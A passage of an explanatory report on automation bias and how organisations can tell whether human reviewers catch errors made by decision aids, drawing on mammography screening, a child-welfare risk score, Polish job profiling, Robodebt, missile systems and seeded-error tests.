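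People may also search less attentively after a machine has checked. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students look for defects in pictures of circuit boards, either alone or after a robot had marked the defects it found. The robot marked about 95% of the defects correctly but missed five near the end. Students who worked after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, compared with 4.2 for those who worked alone. Both groups uncovered nearly the whole board and did not rush, so the students who worked after the robot seem to have looked at defects without noticing them.

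These experiments support keeping the first verdict hidden, at least until the second reviewer has recorded her own. The EU AI Act's two-person check of biometric matches similarly requires the two people to verify the match separately. But if both reviewers begin with the same recommendation from the aid, it can still mislead them both, even when they can't see each other's verdicts.

### Double reading of mammograms

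Breast screening has used second reviewers on a large scale for years. According to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, two radiologists read every mammogram in most organised European programmes. If they disagree, or if both see something suspicious, the decision on whether to recall the woman for further tests usually goes to consensus or arbitration.

In *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, which covers 257,671 mammograms from southern Denmark, the first reader alone detected 63.7% of cancers, and double reading with arbitration detected 73.9%. Both methods correctly cleared about 98% of healthy women. If the second reader had been equally skilled and had missed cancers independently of the first, detection would have risen to about 87%, so the actual gain was less than half of what independence predicts. Arbitrators may have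 dismissed some cancers that one reader had spotted. The count also includes cancers found up to two years later, some of which may not have been visible at screening.

Software could be a more independent second reader than another radiologist if it makes different mistakes. But it would then disagree with the first reader more often, and people would have to decide which of its alarms are real. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people do this, using past mammograms from 45,602 women at two NHS screening centres. The study kept the first radiologist's original decision and replaced the second reader with a Google system. Pairs drawn from 22 readers then arbitrated under each centre's usual rules, though the results did not affect anyone's care.

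After arbitration, this arrangement was about as accurate as two human readers. It detected 49.2% of cancers, compared with 48.0%, and correctly cleared 96.8% of healthy women, compared with 96.5%. Detection looks low because the study counted cancers found up to 39 months later. These overall figures give little indication of whether people caught the software's errors, which is easier to see from the cases it flagged for recall. Two of the totals in the table are estimates from published percentages.

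| Cases the software recalled | Number | How many the human pair overruled |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer that the original screening had found | about 332 | 13 (4%) |
| Cancer that came to light later | about 105 | 80 (76%) |
| No cancer | 3,124 | 2,307 (74%) |

The pairs overruled about three-quarters of the software's false alarms and kept nearly all of its correct recalls for cancers that the original readers had found. But they overruled its correct recalls for cancers diagnosed later as often as they overruled its false alarms. They apparently could not tell correct recalls from false alarms in the cases where the software could have helped most.

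This comparison is slightly unfair to the pairs, because the cancers in the top row are by definition ones that human readers had already been able to spot. At one centre, cases that both the first reader and the software recalled also went straight to further tests, which lowers the 4%. Experts had recorded the position of the cancer in 84 of the 93 overruled cancer cases, and in 36 of those the software had correctly recalled the case but marked the wrong place. The readers could also compare the images with older mammograms, which the software did not analyse. Older mammograms are useful independent evidence, but Warren and colleagues suggest that some readers may have dismissed a real cancer because they saw no change.

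The software also missed cancers. It marked nothing in about 20 of the 352 cases in which the original screening had found cancer, and the first radiologist had flagged about 17 of those 20. The 352 cases include only cancers that at least one of the two original readers had flagged, so 17 out of 20 probably overstates how often radiologists catch the software's misses in general. The first radiologist had also read the images years earlier, without the software, so this study couldn't test whether radiologists look less carefully when they know that software will read the same images.

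Replacing the second reader with software halved the number of initial readings but increased arbitrations from 3,449 to 5,283. In *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, a simulation with 275,900 cases, the share of cases needing arbitration rose from 3.3% to 12.3%. Some of the time saved on reading is therefore spent judging the software's alarms. The effect also depends on which reader the software replaces. In *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, the second readers were more experienced and more accurate than the first, so replacing them removed the stronger check.

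A more cautious arrangement keeps both radiologists and adds the software. In the prospective study *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's result. The software could add its highest-risk cases to the consensus meeting, where the radiologists saw its output, but it could not remove a case that a radiologist had flagged. With this arrangement, radiologists cannot be reassured during their own reading by the lack of a software flag, but it saves no reading time.

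### Does it help to make people answerable?

People can feel less responsible for a task when they share it with colleagues, and the same may happen when they share it with software. In Skitka's first experiment, students who felt they could shift responsibility to the monitor tended to make more errors of both kinds. The obvious remedy is to make a specific person answerable for the result.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), a separate paper from their crew study, that people made fewer errors when the researchers held them accountable for their accuracy or their overall performance. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability and automation, cites this result as evidence that accountability can improve performance, but notes that little research covers people who work with automated systems.

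Results with professionals are less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) had pilots of modern airliners fly simulated flights on which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance, but those who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) also linked the benefit to feeling accountable.

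This link doesn't prove that a sense of responsibility prevents errors. The researchers looked for it only after the main comparison had found no difference, and conscientious pilots may both feel more responsible and check more. Pilots already answer for their work every day, so having to answer to an experimenter as well may add little, whereas students in a laboratory normally answer to nobody. In the personnel experiment, merely reminding people of their responsibility also made no clear difference.

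How an organisation holds people to account probably matters too. The pilots were prone to "remember" cues they had expected but that had not been there. A reviewer who has to explain a decision afterwards might therefore sincerely describe a check she never made, and a second reviewer who relies on her account would repeat the mistake. It would be safer for reviewers to note the evidence at the time, with the page or measurement it came from. Recording each person's verdict separately should also help, because social loafing is more common when nobody can tell who contributed what.

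### A second opinion from other models

Other language models can give a second opinion on every recommendation at little cost. The June 2026 trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this with 72 physicians who had trained in using AI. Each physician assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had inserted serious errors into three of these recommendations.

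Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The rating was the average confidence of three language models. According to the trial's registration, the light would be red if the rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green at 100%.

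Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The score is an average over all six cases, so it doesn't measure how often physicians caught errors. If the whole benefit came from the three cases with errors, it would be about 15 points on those cases. The benefit may also be larger among physicians who read the advice, because the cues appeared only when a physician opened the ChatGPT panel. In the earlier trial with 44 physicians, only about 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

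The researchers did not test the two parts separately. Perhaps the accuracy figure made physicians more sceptical of every recommendation, or perhaps the lights helped them choose which ones to examine. Two more groups, one with only the figure and one with only the lights, would have shown the effect of each part.

A misleading light could do harm. Suppose physicians catch 5 of 10 wrong recommendations without lights. With lights, they catch 80% of the errors marked red but only 20% of the others, because they relax when there is no warning. If the light is red for 7 of the 10, they catch about 6. If it is red for only 3, they catch about 4, fewer than without lights. With these invented figures, the light has to flag more than half of the errors for physicians to catch more than they would without it. A red light on a correct recommendation may also lead a physician to reject good advice.

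The lights may have worked better in the trial than they would in a hospital. The researchers inserted the errors, and a language model would not necessarily make or overlook the same ones. In ordinary use, the errors would be ChatGPT's own, and other models might share them. The planned raters were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.1 also produced the recommendations. All three would judge the same written case, so their agreement would add no new evidence about the patient. If they made the same mistake as ChatGPT, a physician who had rightly doubted the recommendation might see a reassuring light and drop her objection.

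## Do employees act on the errors they notice?

Employees sometimes act on the errors they notice, but they also let errors stand. Call workers in an American child-welfare office followed wrong risk scores less often than correct ones, even when overriding a score required a supervisor's approval. Polish job counsellors changed fewer than one in a hundred of their software's classifications. In Australia, officials objected in writing to a faulty method of calculating welfare debts, but the government kept using it for years.

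None of these cases shows directly how often employees recognise an error and do nothing, because office records contain only people's decisions. Experiments come closer. In the lung disease experiment by Jussupow and colleagues, some novices gave up a correct diagnosis after the software contradicted them. But they had no supervisor to convince, no quota to meet and no form to fill in, all of which might stop an employee from acting on an error they have noticed.

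### A child-welfare hotline with a faulty score

When someone reports suspected child abuse or neglect to the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. In August 2016, the county gave these workers a decision aid that uses government records to rate the risk to the children from 1 to 20. If a child's predicted risk of being removed from home scored 18 or more, the aid labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in". The worker could decide against investigating such a case only with a supervisor's approval.

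Some of the scores were wrong because a technical fault often made the database return zeros in place of real information, such as a family's earlier contact with child welfare. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out what the aid should have displayed and compared it with what workers saw and did. They excluded calls that the law required workers to investigate and families already under investigation, which left 11,802 cases. Most of the displayed scores were correct or nearly correct.

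| Cases | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Should have had the "mandatory" label, before the aid existed | 58% |
| Should have had the "mandatory" label, after the aid arrived | 71% |
| Displayed the "mandatory" label, rightly or wrongly | 66% |
| Displayed the "mandatory" label by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed a score of 11–15 that was too low | almost 60% |
| Displayed a score of 11–15 that was correct or too high | about 30% |

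Workers paid some attention to the aid. After they got it, they still investigated about 45% of all cases, probably because the agency investigates as many as its resources allow, but they chose more of the cases that the aid rated as risky.

The workers were good at compensating for scores that were too low. Cases that should have been labelled "mandatory" were about as likely to lead to an investigation whatever score the screen showed, even when it was more than 12 points too low. When workers investigated cases with an understated score of 11 to 15, the agency offered services to more than half of the families, compared with 15% for other cases in that range. So the workers seem to have picked out families who needed help.

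Workers did less well with scores that were too high. Below the highest range, they treated overstated scores much like correct ones. In the highest range, they rejected 43% of the mistaken "mandatory" labels and probably about 29% of the correct ones, which gives a d′ of only about 0.4. This d′ is rough, and the two percentages are not a true catch rate and false alarm rate. A label could be wrong because the score was one point too high, and a worker might have a good reason not to investigate a correctly labeled case, such as a recent investigation of the same family.

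### Why could the call workers correct the scores?

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the most important reason is that workers had other information. They heard the call themselves and could open the county's records, which still contained the history that the aid had counted as zero. They also had time to look at the records and knew how to read them, because they had done the job before the aid existed. Staff who join later may never acquire that skill. The guidelines strongly encouraged workers to investigate the highest-scoring cases, but workers were free to disagree with the score because the predicted risk was only one of the factors that mattered.

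The researchers based these explanations on discussions with the county's staff and on their own reading of the data. All the workers had the same access and freedom, so the study can't show how much either contributed.

The study also can't show that anyone noticed an error. A worker who had just heard an alarming call might have sent an investigator without considering the displayed score. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have detected the fault if the aid had displayed the data behind its scores, which implies that they didn't detect it. They could correct individual cases without realising that the software was broken.

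The study also doesn't measure how much harm the wrong scores did. Workers investigated 57% of the cases with a mistaken "mandatory" label, but they might have investigated nearly as many without it. Comparing those cases with similar ones from before the aid was introduced would help, but nobody can reproduce the fault on the older calls. A score counts as "wrong" if it differs from what the aid would have calculated with the right data, and that corrected score could itself be a poor guide to whether a child was in danger.

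### Polish counsellors who rarely changed a profile

In 2014, Poland's public employment service began sorting unemployed people into three "profiles" with a 24-item questionnaire. The software filled in eight items from existing records, a counsellor entered the rest after an interview, and an algorithm calculated the profile. About a third of people ended up in the third profile, which excluded them from most training and job programmes. Counsellors could change the result, but they had to type a justification, and an on-screen message reminded them that the system recorded every change.

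In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report, based on ministry data, that counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles. Almost half (49.3%) had changed at least one, so many knew how to change a profile but very rarely did.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska attribute this partly to the justification, which took time to write and which the ministry could inspect. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, staff mostly lacked the time to consider the results in detail and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change. The shortage of time is well documented. There were 234 unemployed people for each counsellor in 2014, and the average interview that December lasted about five minutes. The justification and the fear of supervisors plausibly discouraged changes, but nobody compared offices that required a justification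 with offices that didn't.

Nobody knows how many of the profiles were wrong, either. If one in ten was wrong, the 0.58% that counsellors changed would include fewer than 6% of the errors, even if every change was a correction. If hardly any were wrong, changing 0.58% might have been enough. That seems unlikely, because 80% of local job centres told a government evaluation that the system should change, and 44% said that profiling was useless in their daily work. However, these are opinions about the system as a whole, and they don't show what counsellors thought about individual jobseekers.

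The figure also doesn't capture any influence counsellors had through the answers they entered. Unemployed people didn't see the list of possible answers, so the counsellor decided which box fitted what they had said. Homelessness, for example, was not on the list of obstacles to finding work, so some counsellors ticked "too much competition" or "health restrictions" instead. A counsellor who disagreed with the likely profile could presumably tick different boxes instead of overriding the result. Other counsellors made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the algorithm calculated, so some of the recorded changes may have left people with less help than before.

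Practice also varied between offices. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff in many offices treated the computer's result as final, while in others it was one part of a broader assessment. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same system published in July 2025, combined several research methods and sorted the influences on staff into four types: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. It mainly argues that researchers studying oversight have concentrated on the limits of people's thinking and neglected the conditions they work in.

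Call workers in Allegheny County rejected a much larger share, 34% of the "mandatory" labels, although they needed a supervisor's approval to do so. A formal hurdle alone therefore doesn't explain why Polish counsellors rejected so few. One difference is that the call workers already had a decision to make and the score was added to it, while in Poland the software produced the decision and counsellors could finish the task by doing nothing more. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the Allegheny figure covers only the riskiest cases and the Polish figure covers everybody.

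### Two missile systems with different rules

Organisations can also give people very different roles in operating similar technology. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar and can identify them automatically. Depending on the setting, they either flag a threat and leave a person to fire, or fire automatically unless a person stops them.

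The Army's 2002 guidance for the Patriot missile system made automatic firing the default, because operators have very little time to respond to a ballistic missile. Critics cited by Kahn and colleagues say that training relied on rote drills and gave operators little practice in judging for themselves. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot units misidentified two friendly aircraft, and three people died. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was not in automatic mode and an operator confirmed the attack. The operators had full authority to refuse, but they probably didn't recognise the error, and their training had not prepared them to look for one.

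The Navy relies more on people. Several qualified sailors take part in identifying an aircraft, and they can do it by hand even when AEGIS is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warns that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft may malfunction. But it also tells crews to assume that an aircraft is an enemy if they are short of time and can't get the correct reply, so crews could distrust the equipment without firing more slowly.

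In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with AEGIS, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly identified the plane as civilian and climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a descending military aircraft. This was the opposite of the Patriot error because the crew went against a system that was right.

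Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army's choices favoured the machine's decisions, that the Navy's favoured human decisions, and that neither approach removed the risk. The comparison can't show which approach causes fewer errors, because it rests on a few accidents fifteen years apart, in different kinds of fighting, with no count of the occasions when crews made the right decision. The training manual also dates from after the Vincennes disaster, so it may not describe what that crew had learned.

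### Who listened to warnings about Robodebt?

Call workers in Allegheny County could correct for a wrong score by making a different decision. Employees have fewer options when the fault lies in a method their superiors chose, as in Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Robodebt took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight over the full year, so she wrongly appears to have been earning while she claimed benefits, and to owe money.

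The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), an official inquiry, found that averaging, as the scheme used it, was inaccurate and did not comply with the law on calculating income. In *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, Macdonald (2023) searched the commission's report for the warnings that public servants had given.

The first warnings came before the scheme began. In 2014, an assistant director at the Department of Human Services, which was to run it, had reservations because nobody had tested the proposal with legal or policy experts. A director shared her doubts but felt time pressure to move it forward. That November, an official at the Department of Social Services wrote that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. In January 2015, another official drafted an email saying that neither policy nor law supported the proposal, but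 that wording was toned down before the email reached its readers. So some of the people who saw the problem passed the proposal on anyway.

Front-line staff saw the results in individual cases. In early 2016, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, began writing to her supervisor and an internal help desk. "We are being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists", she wrote, comparing this to committing fraud. A year later she wrote to the head of the department, who she feared was being misled about the scheme. The Canberra Times reports that Taylor was one of several public servants who told the commission that their concerns had not been taken seriously.

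Objections from outside the department did not stop the scheme quickly either. In July 2017, an official at the tax office demanded an assurance about how the department was using its data and told it to stop if it couldn't give one. That same month, a barrister argued at a conference that averaging was unlawful. The department's general counsel was in the audience and sent a summary to the department's head. In September 2019, the solicitor-general advised that averaged tax data could not by itself show that someone had been overpaid. Two months later, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts on averaged income alone, five years after the email from Social Services and more than three and a half years after Taylor's first warnings. In 2020, the government decided to reduce to zero all debts based on averaging.

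The dates and wording of the warnings are strong evidence because they come from emails written at the time. Other parts of the account rest on what people told the commission years later, such as that they had felt silenced or that some had left the public service because of it. There is usually no royal commission when managers listen to a warning and fix the fault, so we can't use Robodebt to estimate how often organisations ignore their staff.

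### When is it safer to say nothing?

An employee who suspects an error has to weigh what might happen to her if she overrides the aid against what might happen if she doesn't. Let p be the probability, in her own judgement, that the aid is wrong. Overriding costs her some extra work, W. If the override turns out to be a mistake, she gets an amount of blame O, and if she follows the aid and it turns out to be wrong, she gets an amount F. If she considers only her own interests, she should override when

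p × F > W + (1 − p) × O

which is the same as

p > (W + O) / (F + O)

The table uses invented values to show how sure she would have to be.

| Situation | W | O | F | Overrides if she is more than... |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra work, equal blame | 0 | 10 | 10 | 50% sure |
| Some extra work, equal blame | 2 | 10 | 10 | 60% sure |
| Some extra work, little blame for following the aid | 2 | 10 | 3 | 92% sure |
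| Some extra work, almost no blame for following the aid | 2 | 10 | 1 | never |

In the third row, an employee who is 85% sure that the aid is wrong will still approve its recommendation. A course that made her better at spotting errors would change little, because she has already spotted this one. The formula leaves out one reason to override the aid, which is that most employees care about the people their decisions affect. Taylor, for example, kept writing although she had little to gain from it.

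The cases give uneven support for the things that might hold people back.

| Possible obstacle | Counted or documented at the time | Based on testimony or interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of authority | Allegheny workers rejected 34% of "mandatory" labels, with approval | Freedom to disagree helped them correct the scores |
| Extra work | Polish counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles | The written justification put them off |
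| Targets | Polish offices could earn money for bonuses through good results | A manager chose the most promising clients for this reason |
| Unequal blame | The Polish software warned that it registered changes | Counsellors feared their supervisors |
| Reports that lead nowhere | Years of emails about Robodebt | Staff felt that nobody took them seriously |

Authority seems to be necessary, but it isn't enough. Patriot operators and Polish counsellors both had it but used it seldom or wrongly. The law makes a similar distinction. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a paper on European data-protection rules, cites official guidelines that count a decision as fully automated unless its oversight is "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", but adds that nobody has yet fully defined meaningful intervention. New software can also make responsibilities unclear. AUTO-WELF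 (2025), a research project on automated welfare, notes that new systems often change what caseworkers do and what they answer for.

The extra work of overriding a recommendation is probably the easiest obstacle to remove. An organisation could ask for a one-line justification instead of a paragraph. It could also ask for reasons on a random sample of accepted recommendations, so that accepting is no longer always the quicker choice. Dropping the requirement to give reasons would be a mistake, because they are often the only clue to what went wrong with the aid.

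Targets can discourage staff from overriding a system even when nobody intends them to. Polish job centres with better results received extra money that they could share among staff. One senior manager told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that he picked clients who were sure to turn up and do well, and that this brought in bonuses. A counsellor who moves a hard-to-place person out of the third profile adds someone who may lower the office's results. Bonuses may therefore discourage such changes, but this is an inference, since nobody measured their effect. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that productivity targets and pressure from above make it reasonable for officials to defer, because they lose more than they gain by questioning the system. He is a psychological researcher writing about policy, and the experiments he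 draws on did not take place in government offices.

The evidence on blame is the weakest, although blame may matter most. AlgorithmWatch reports that the counsellors feared repercussions, but not how many did or whether a supervisor ever punished anyone. In Australia, an official taskforce found that two former heads of the department and ten other public servants had breached the code of conduct, according to SBS. Those findings came after the royal commission, years too late to influence a compliance officer deciding in 2016 whether to raise a debt she didn't believe in.

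Increasing the blame for following a wrong recommendation could make employees reject too many sound ones, and experiments on accountability have had mixed results. Protecting employees who override in good faith instead makes them more willing to override. Telling them clearly what their job is may also help. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) had four groups of three people with relevant expertise check an AI system's marking of student tests and then discuss the work. Many checked every test and found this frustrating and ineffective. Participants asked for a clear account of their responsibilities, a meaningful contribution to the result and contact with other reviewers. They made these requests after 20 minutes of checking, and the workshops did not test whether meeting them would lead anyone to correct more errors.

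### Do reports lead to repairs?

An override corrects one case, but the aid will repeat the error unless someone reports it to a person who can fix the aid. In Allegheny County, workers compensated for many wrong scores, but nothing in the study suggests that their decisions led anyone to the fault. Their corrections also reduced the visible damage that could have prompted a search for the cause.

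In Poland, the pressure for change came mostly from outside the job centres. Panoptykon, a digital rights organisation, went to court to obtain the scoring rules. State auditors found that the system was ineffective and could lead to discrimination, and in 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that the government should not have decided by itself which data to use. The government then moved to abolish profiling by December 2019. The counsellors' typed justifications might have revealed the same problems earlier, for instance if hundreds of them had mentioned homelessness. Neither account of the system mentions anyone checking the justifications for such patterns.

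Whoever collects such notes needs the power to change or suspend the aid. If twenty call workers each write in the same month that the score leaves out a family history they can see in the records, any one note could be a misunderstanding. Together, they suggest a broken database query, which a technician could test for in an afternoon. Telling the workers what came of their notes would probably encourage them to write more, but no organisation in these cases tried it, so its effect is unknown.

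## How can an organisation test whether its reviewers catch errors?

An organisation can test its reviewers by auditing a random sample of finished cases or by planting known errors among real cases. Audits show how reviewers handle the decision aid's own errors, but finding each error takes a lot of expert time. Planted errors take less work to collect in large numbers, but they may be easier to spot than real ones. Often the only figure an organisation has is the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers change or reject, which by itself is weak evidence of whether they catch errors.

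### Why does the override rate mislead?

A low override rate, like that of the Polish counsellors, can mean that an aid is nearly always right or that reviewers let most of its errors through. If reviewers override a recommendation whenever they think it is wrong, then

override rate = error rate × catch rate + (1 − error rate) × false alarm rate

All four invented offices in the table have an override rate of about 5%.

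| Office | Recommendations that are wrong | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Errors that get through per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 90% | 0.5% | 5 |
| B | 10% | 41% | 1% | 59 |
| C | 20% | 25% | 0% | 150 |
| D | 5% | 5% | 5% | about 48 |

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a conceptual paper on software security, proposes comparing the override rate with the aid's measured error rate. If reviewers override the aid less often than it is wrong, they must be missing some of its errors. But the comparison can't confirm that reviewers are catching errors. In offices A and D, the override rate matches the error rate, yet the reviewers in D reject recommendations at random.

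### Auditing finished cases

In a blind audit, experts decide a random sample of finished cases again from the original evidence, without seeing the aid's recommendation or the reviewer's decision. They then compare their own decision, the aid's recommendation and the reviewer's decision. The sample has to be random because the cases people complain about are not typical, and many people never complain.

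Blinding the people who recheck old cases matters because errors look more obvious to someone who knows the outcome. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, cite estimates that radiologists miss between 10% and 35% of breast cancers. The estimate depends partly on whether the person rereading an old mammogram knows that a cancer was found later.

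Auditors can save time by sampling accepted and overridden recommendations separately. Suppose reviewers accept 9,800 recommendations in a month and override 200. Auditors check all 200 overrides and find that the aid was wrong in 150 of them. They also check 500 of the accepted recommendations and find 10 errors, or 2%, which suggests about 196 errors in all 9,800. The reviewers therefore caught 150 of roughly 346 errors, or 43%, and rejected about 0.5% of the correct recommendations.

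The 43% catch rate is imprecise because it depends on only 10 missed errors. The true share of errors among accepted recommendations could plausibly be between 1.1% and 3.6%, which puts the catch rate between about 30% and 58%. An audit like this also counts an error as caught only if the reviewer acted on it, not if they noticed it but let it stand.

Auditors can learn more if they record when each error was found. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), a proposal for companies that use AI in their own research, suggests recording whether and how a person reviewed each sampled output, how much AI helped with the review, and how serious any defects were. The record would also show whether each defect was found during review, after review or only once the output was in use. A benefits office could similarly separate errors found before a payment, after it and on appeal.

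The same method can show whether an aid is accurate enough to need little checking, but auditors need to assess its original recommendations, before any reviewer corrects them. If an aid is wrong in 1% of cases, the chance that 300 random cases contain no errors is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So if auditors check 300 random cases and find no errors, the organisation can be 95% confident that the aid errs in at most 1% of cases. Lijo gives the general rule, which is to divide 3 by the maximum error rate to be shown, so a maximum of 0.1% requires about 3,000 cases without an error. An organisation that expects to find one error should plan for about 475 cases to support the 1% claim. The result applies only to the version of the aid and the kind of case that the auditors sampled.

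### Planting errors without harming anyone

Evans and colleagues show how to place test cases in real work. Over nine months, they added 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. Each case had a fictitious name, date of birth and identification number, and a matching medical history. The hospital's system kept these cases out of its official reports. A radiologist learned that a case was a test only if she tried to file a final report of something abnormal. The radiologists had consented to the study, but none reported that a test case had seemed unusual.

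A benefits office could do something similar with fictitious claims, or with closed claims under new names. The aid would give the wrong recommendation on some of them. The system would have to block every payment and letter for these test claims, and someone outside the team would need to keep a list of them so they could be removed from official statistics and from any data used to retrain the aid. It would be wrong to put a false recommendation on a live claim, because a real person could lose their income if the reviewer missed it.

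The office also needs test cases with correct recommendations to measure false alarms. Evans and colleagues included 50 normal mammograms for this reason, and Ghanem recommends flaw-free controls that match the seeded errors.

Some organisations check an aid's output with software before a person sees it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies measure the share of seeded flaws that pass both their automated monitors and their human reviewers. This is the right measure of the remaining risk, but it can hide poor reviewing. If monitors stop 90 of 100 seeded flaws and reviewers catch 2 of the other 10, only 8% get through, even though reviewers missed 80% of the flaws that reached them. The paper also proposes measuring how long it takes to flag, review and fix a problem, which is useful where errors do more harm the longer they go uncorrected.

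### Fictional threats at airports

Airport security has used seeded errors on a very large scale. In threat image projection, software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener spots it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at many European airports must detect a minimum share of these fictional threats. Those who don't must take further training and pass a test before they can screen bags again.

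As with omission errors, nobody has pointed the threat out to the screener, so the test can't show whether she would overrule a recommendation.

Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, compared how well screeners detected projected threats with how well they did in covert tests, a more realistic measure in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. She used four years of records from one airport, covering about 1.2 million projected threats and 1,194 covert tests. Screeners who detected more projected threats were also more likely to detect the real items. But screeners found only 79.5% of the real items, a lower share than of the projected threats. Projected threats therefore seem useful for comparing screeners, but they overstate how much a screener would catch.

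Many of these systems cannot measure false alarms, because they add threats to bags but have no bags that are known to be harmless. Buser describes a newer method that solves this by showing complete stored images of bags, with or without a threat. It works only where screeners can't see the real bag.

### How many seeded errors does a test need?

Suppose a team catches 26 of 40 seeded errors, or 65%. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range for its true catch rate:

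[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.65, n is 40 and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result is 0.637 ± 0.142, or about 50% to 78%. With 40 errors, the team can't tell whether it catches half of all errors or more than three-quarters. If it also rejects 4 of 40 correct recommendations, its false alarm rate is 10%, with an interval of about 4% to 23%.

Judging an individual takes even longer. Buser found that ranking screeners with a reliability of 0.7 took about 100 projected threats per screener. Reliability runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistent the ranking would be with a different set of threats. She recommends at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the screener. By the formula she used, that would take about 170 threats.

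The five officers in the invented benefits office each check 24 files a day, or about 2,900 in 120 working days. If 2% of these files contained seeded errors, each officer would see about 58 of them and the team about 290. The team's 290 may be enough to assess the team as a whole, but 58 is too few to justify disciplining or rewarding an individual officer. Buser's figures come from a single airport, and an office whose staff differ more in skill would need fewer cases to rank them.

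### People miss more when errors are rare

The share of errors that people catch in a test depends partly on how often errors appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools among overlapping, half-transparent pictures of other objects. People missed a much larger share of the tools when tools were rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In later laboratory studies cited in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people missed at least 40% of targets when targets appeared in 10% of images or fewer.

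*Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found that the effect also occurs in screeners who have just finished their training. In a mobile game about luggage screening, players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of bags but only 27% of the rarest items, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

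Evans and colleagues used their test mammograms to look for the effect in a hospital. With the test cases added, about 1% of the women in the normal workload had cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the 50 test cancers. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 test cases in a laboratory, where half of the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. In the laboratory, all six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the hospital, and at least one found each of the other eight, so the missed cancers were visible on the mammograms.

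False alarms were also somewhat more common in the laboratory (27%, compared with 20%), though the difference was not statistically significant. People usually become readier to report something when targets are common, which increases both detections and false alarms. On these figures, d′ was about 1.8 in the laboratory and 1.4 in the hospital, so the radiologists may also have read more carefully in the laboratory. The number of cancers was not the only difference between the settings, since everyone in the laboratory knew it was a test. But radiologists would presumably be more motivated when they think a patient's health is at stake.

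An employer who tests reviewers with recommendations that are wrong half the time will therefore probably overestimate how many errors reviewers catch in their normal work. Many experiments on decision aids may overestimate this too, because a quarter or half of the advice in them was wrong. However, most research on how rarity affects detection concerns searching images, and reading a benefit claim may be different. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) cites a simple sorting task in which rarity had the opposite effect.

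### Does seeding keep reviewers attentive?

Airports use projected threats partly to counter the low-prevalence effect. The projections also give screeners regular feedback, which real bombs are too rare to provide. The same method might work for reviewers of decision aids, but the evidence is mixed.

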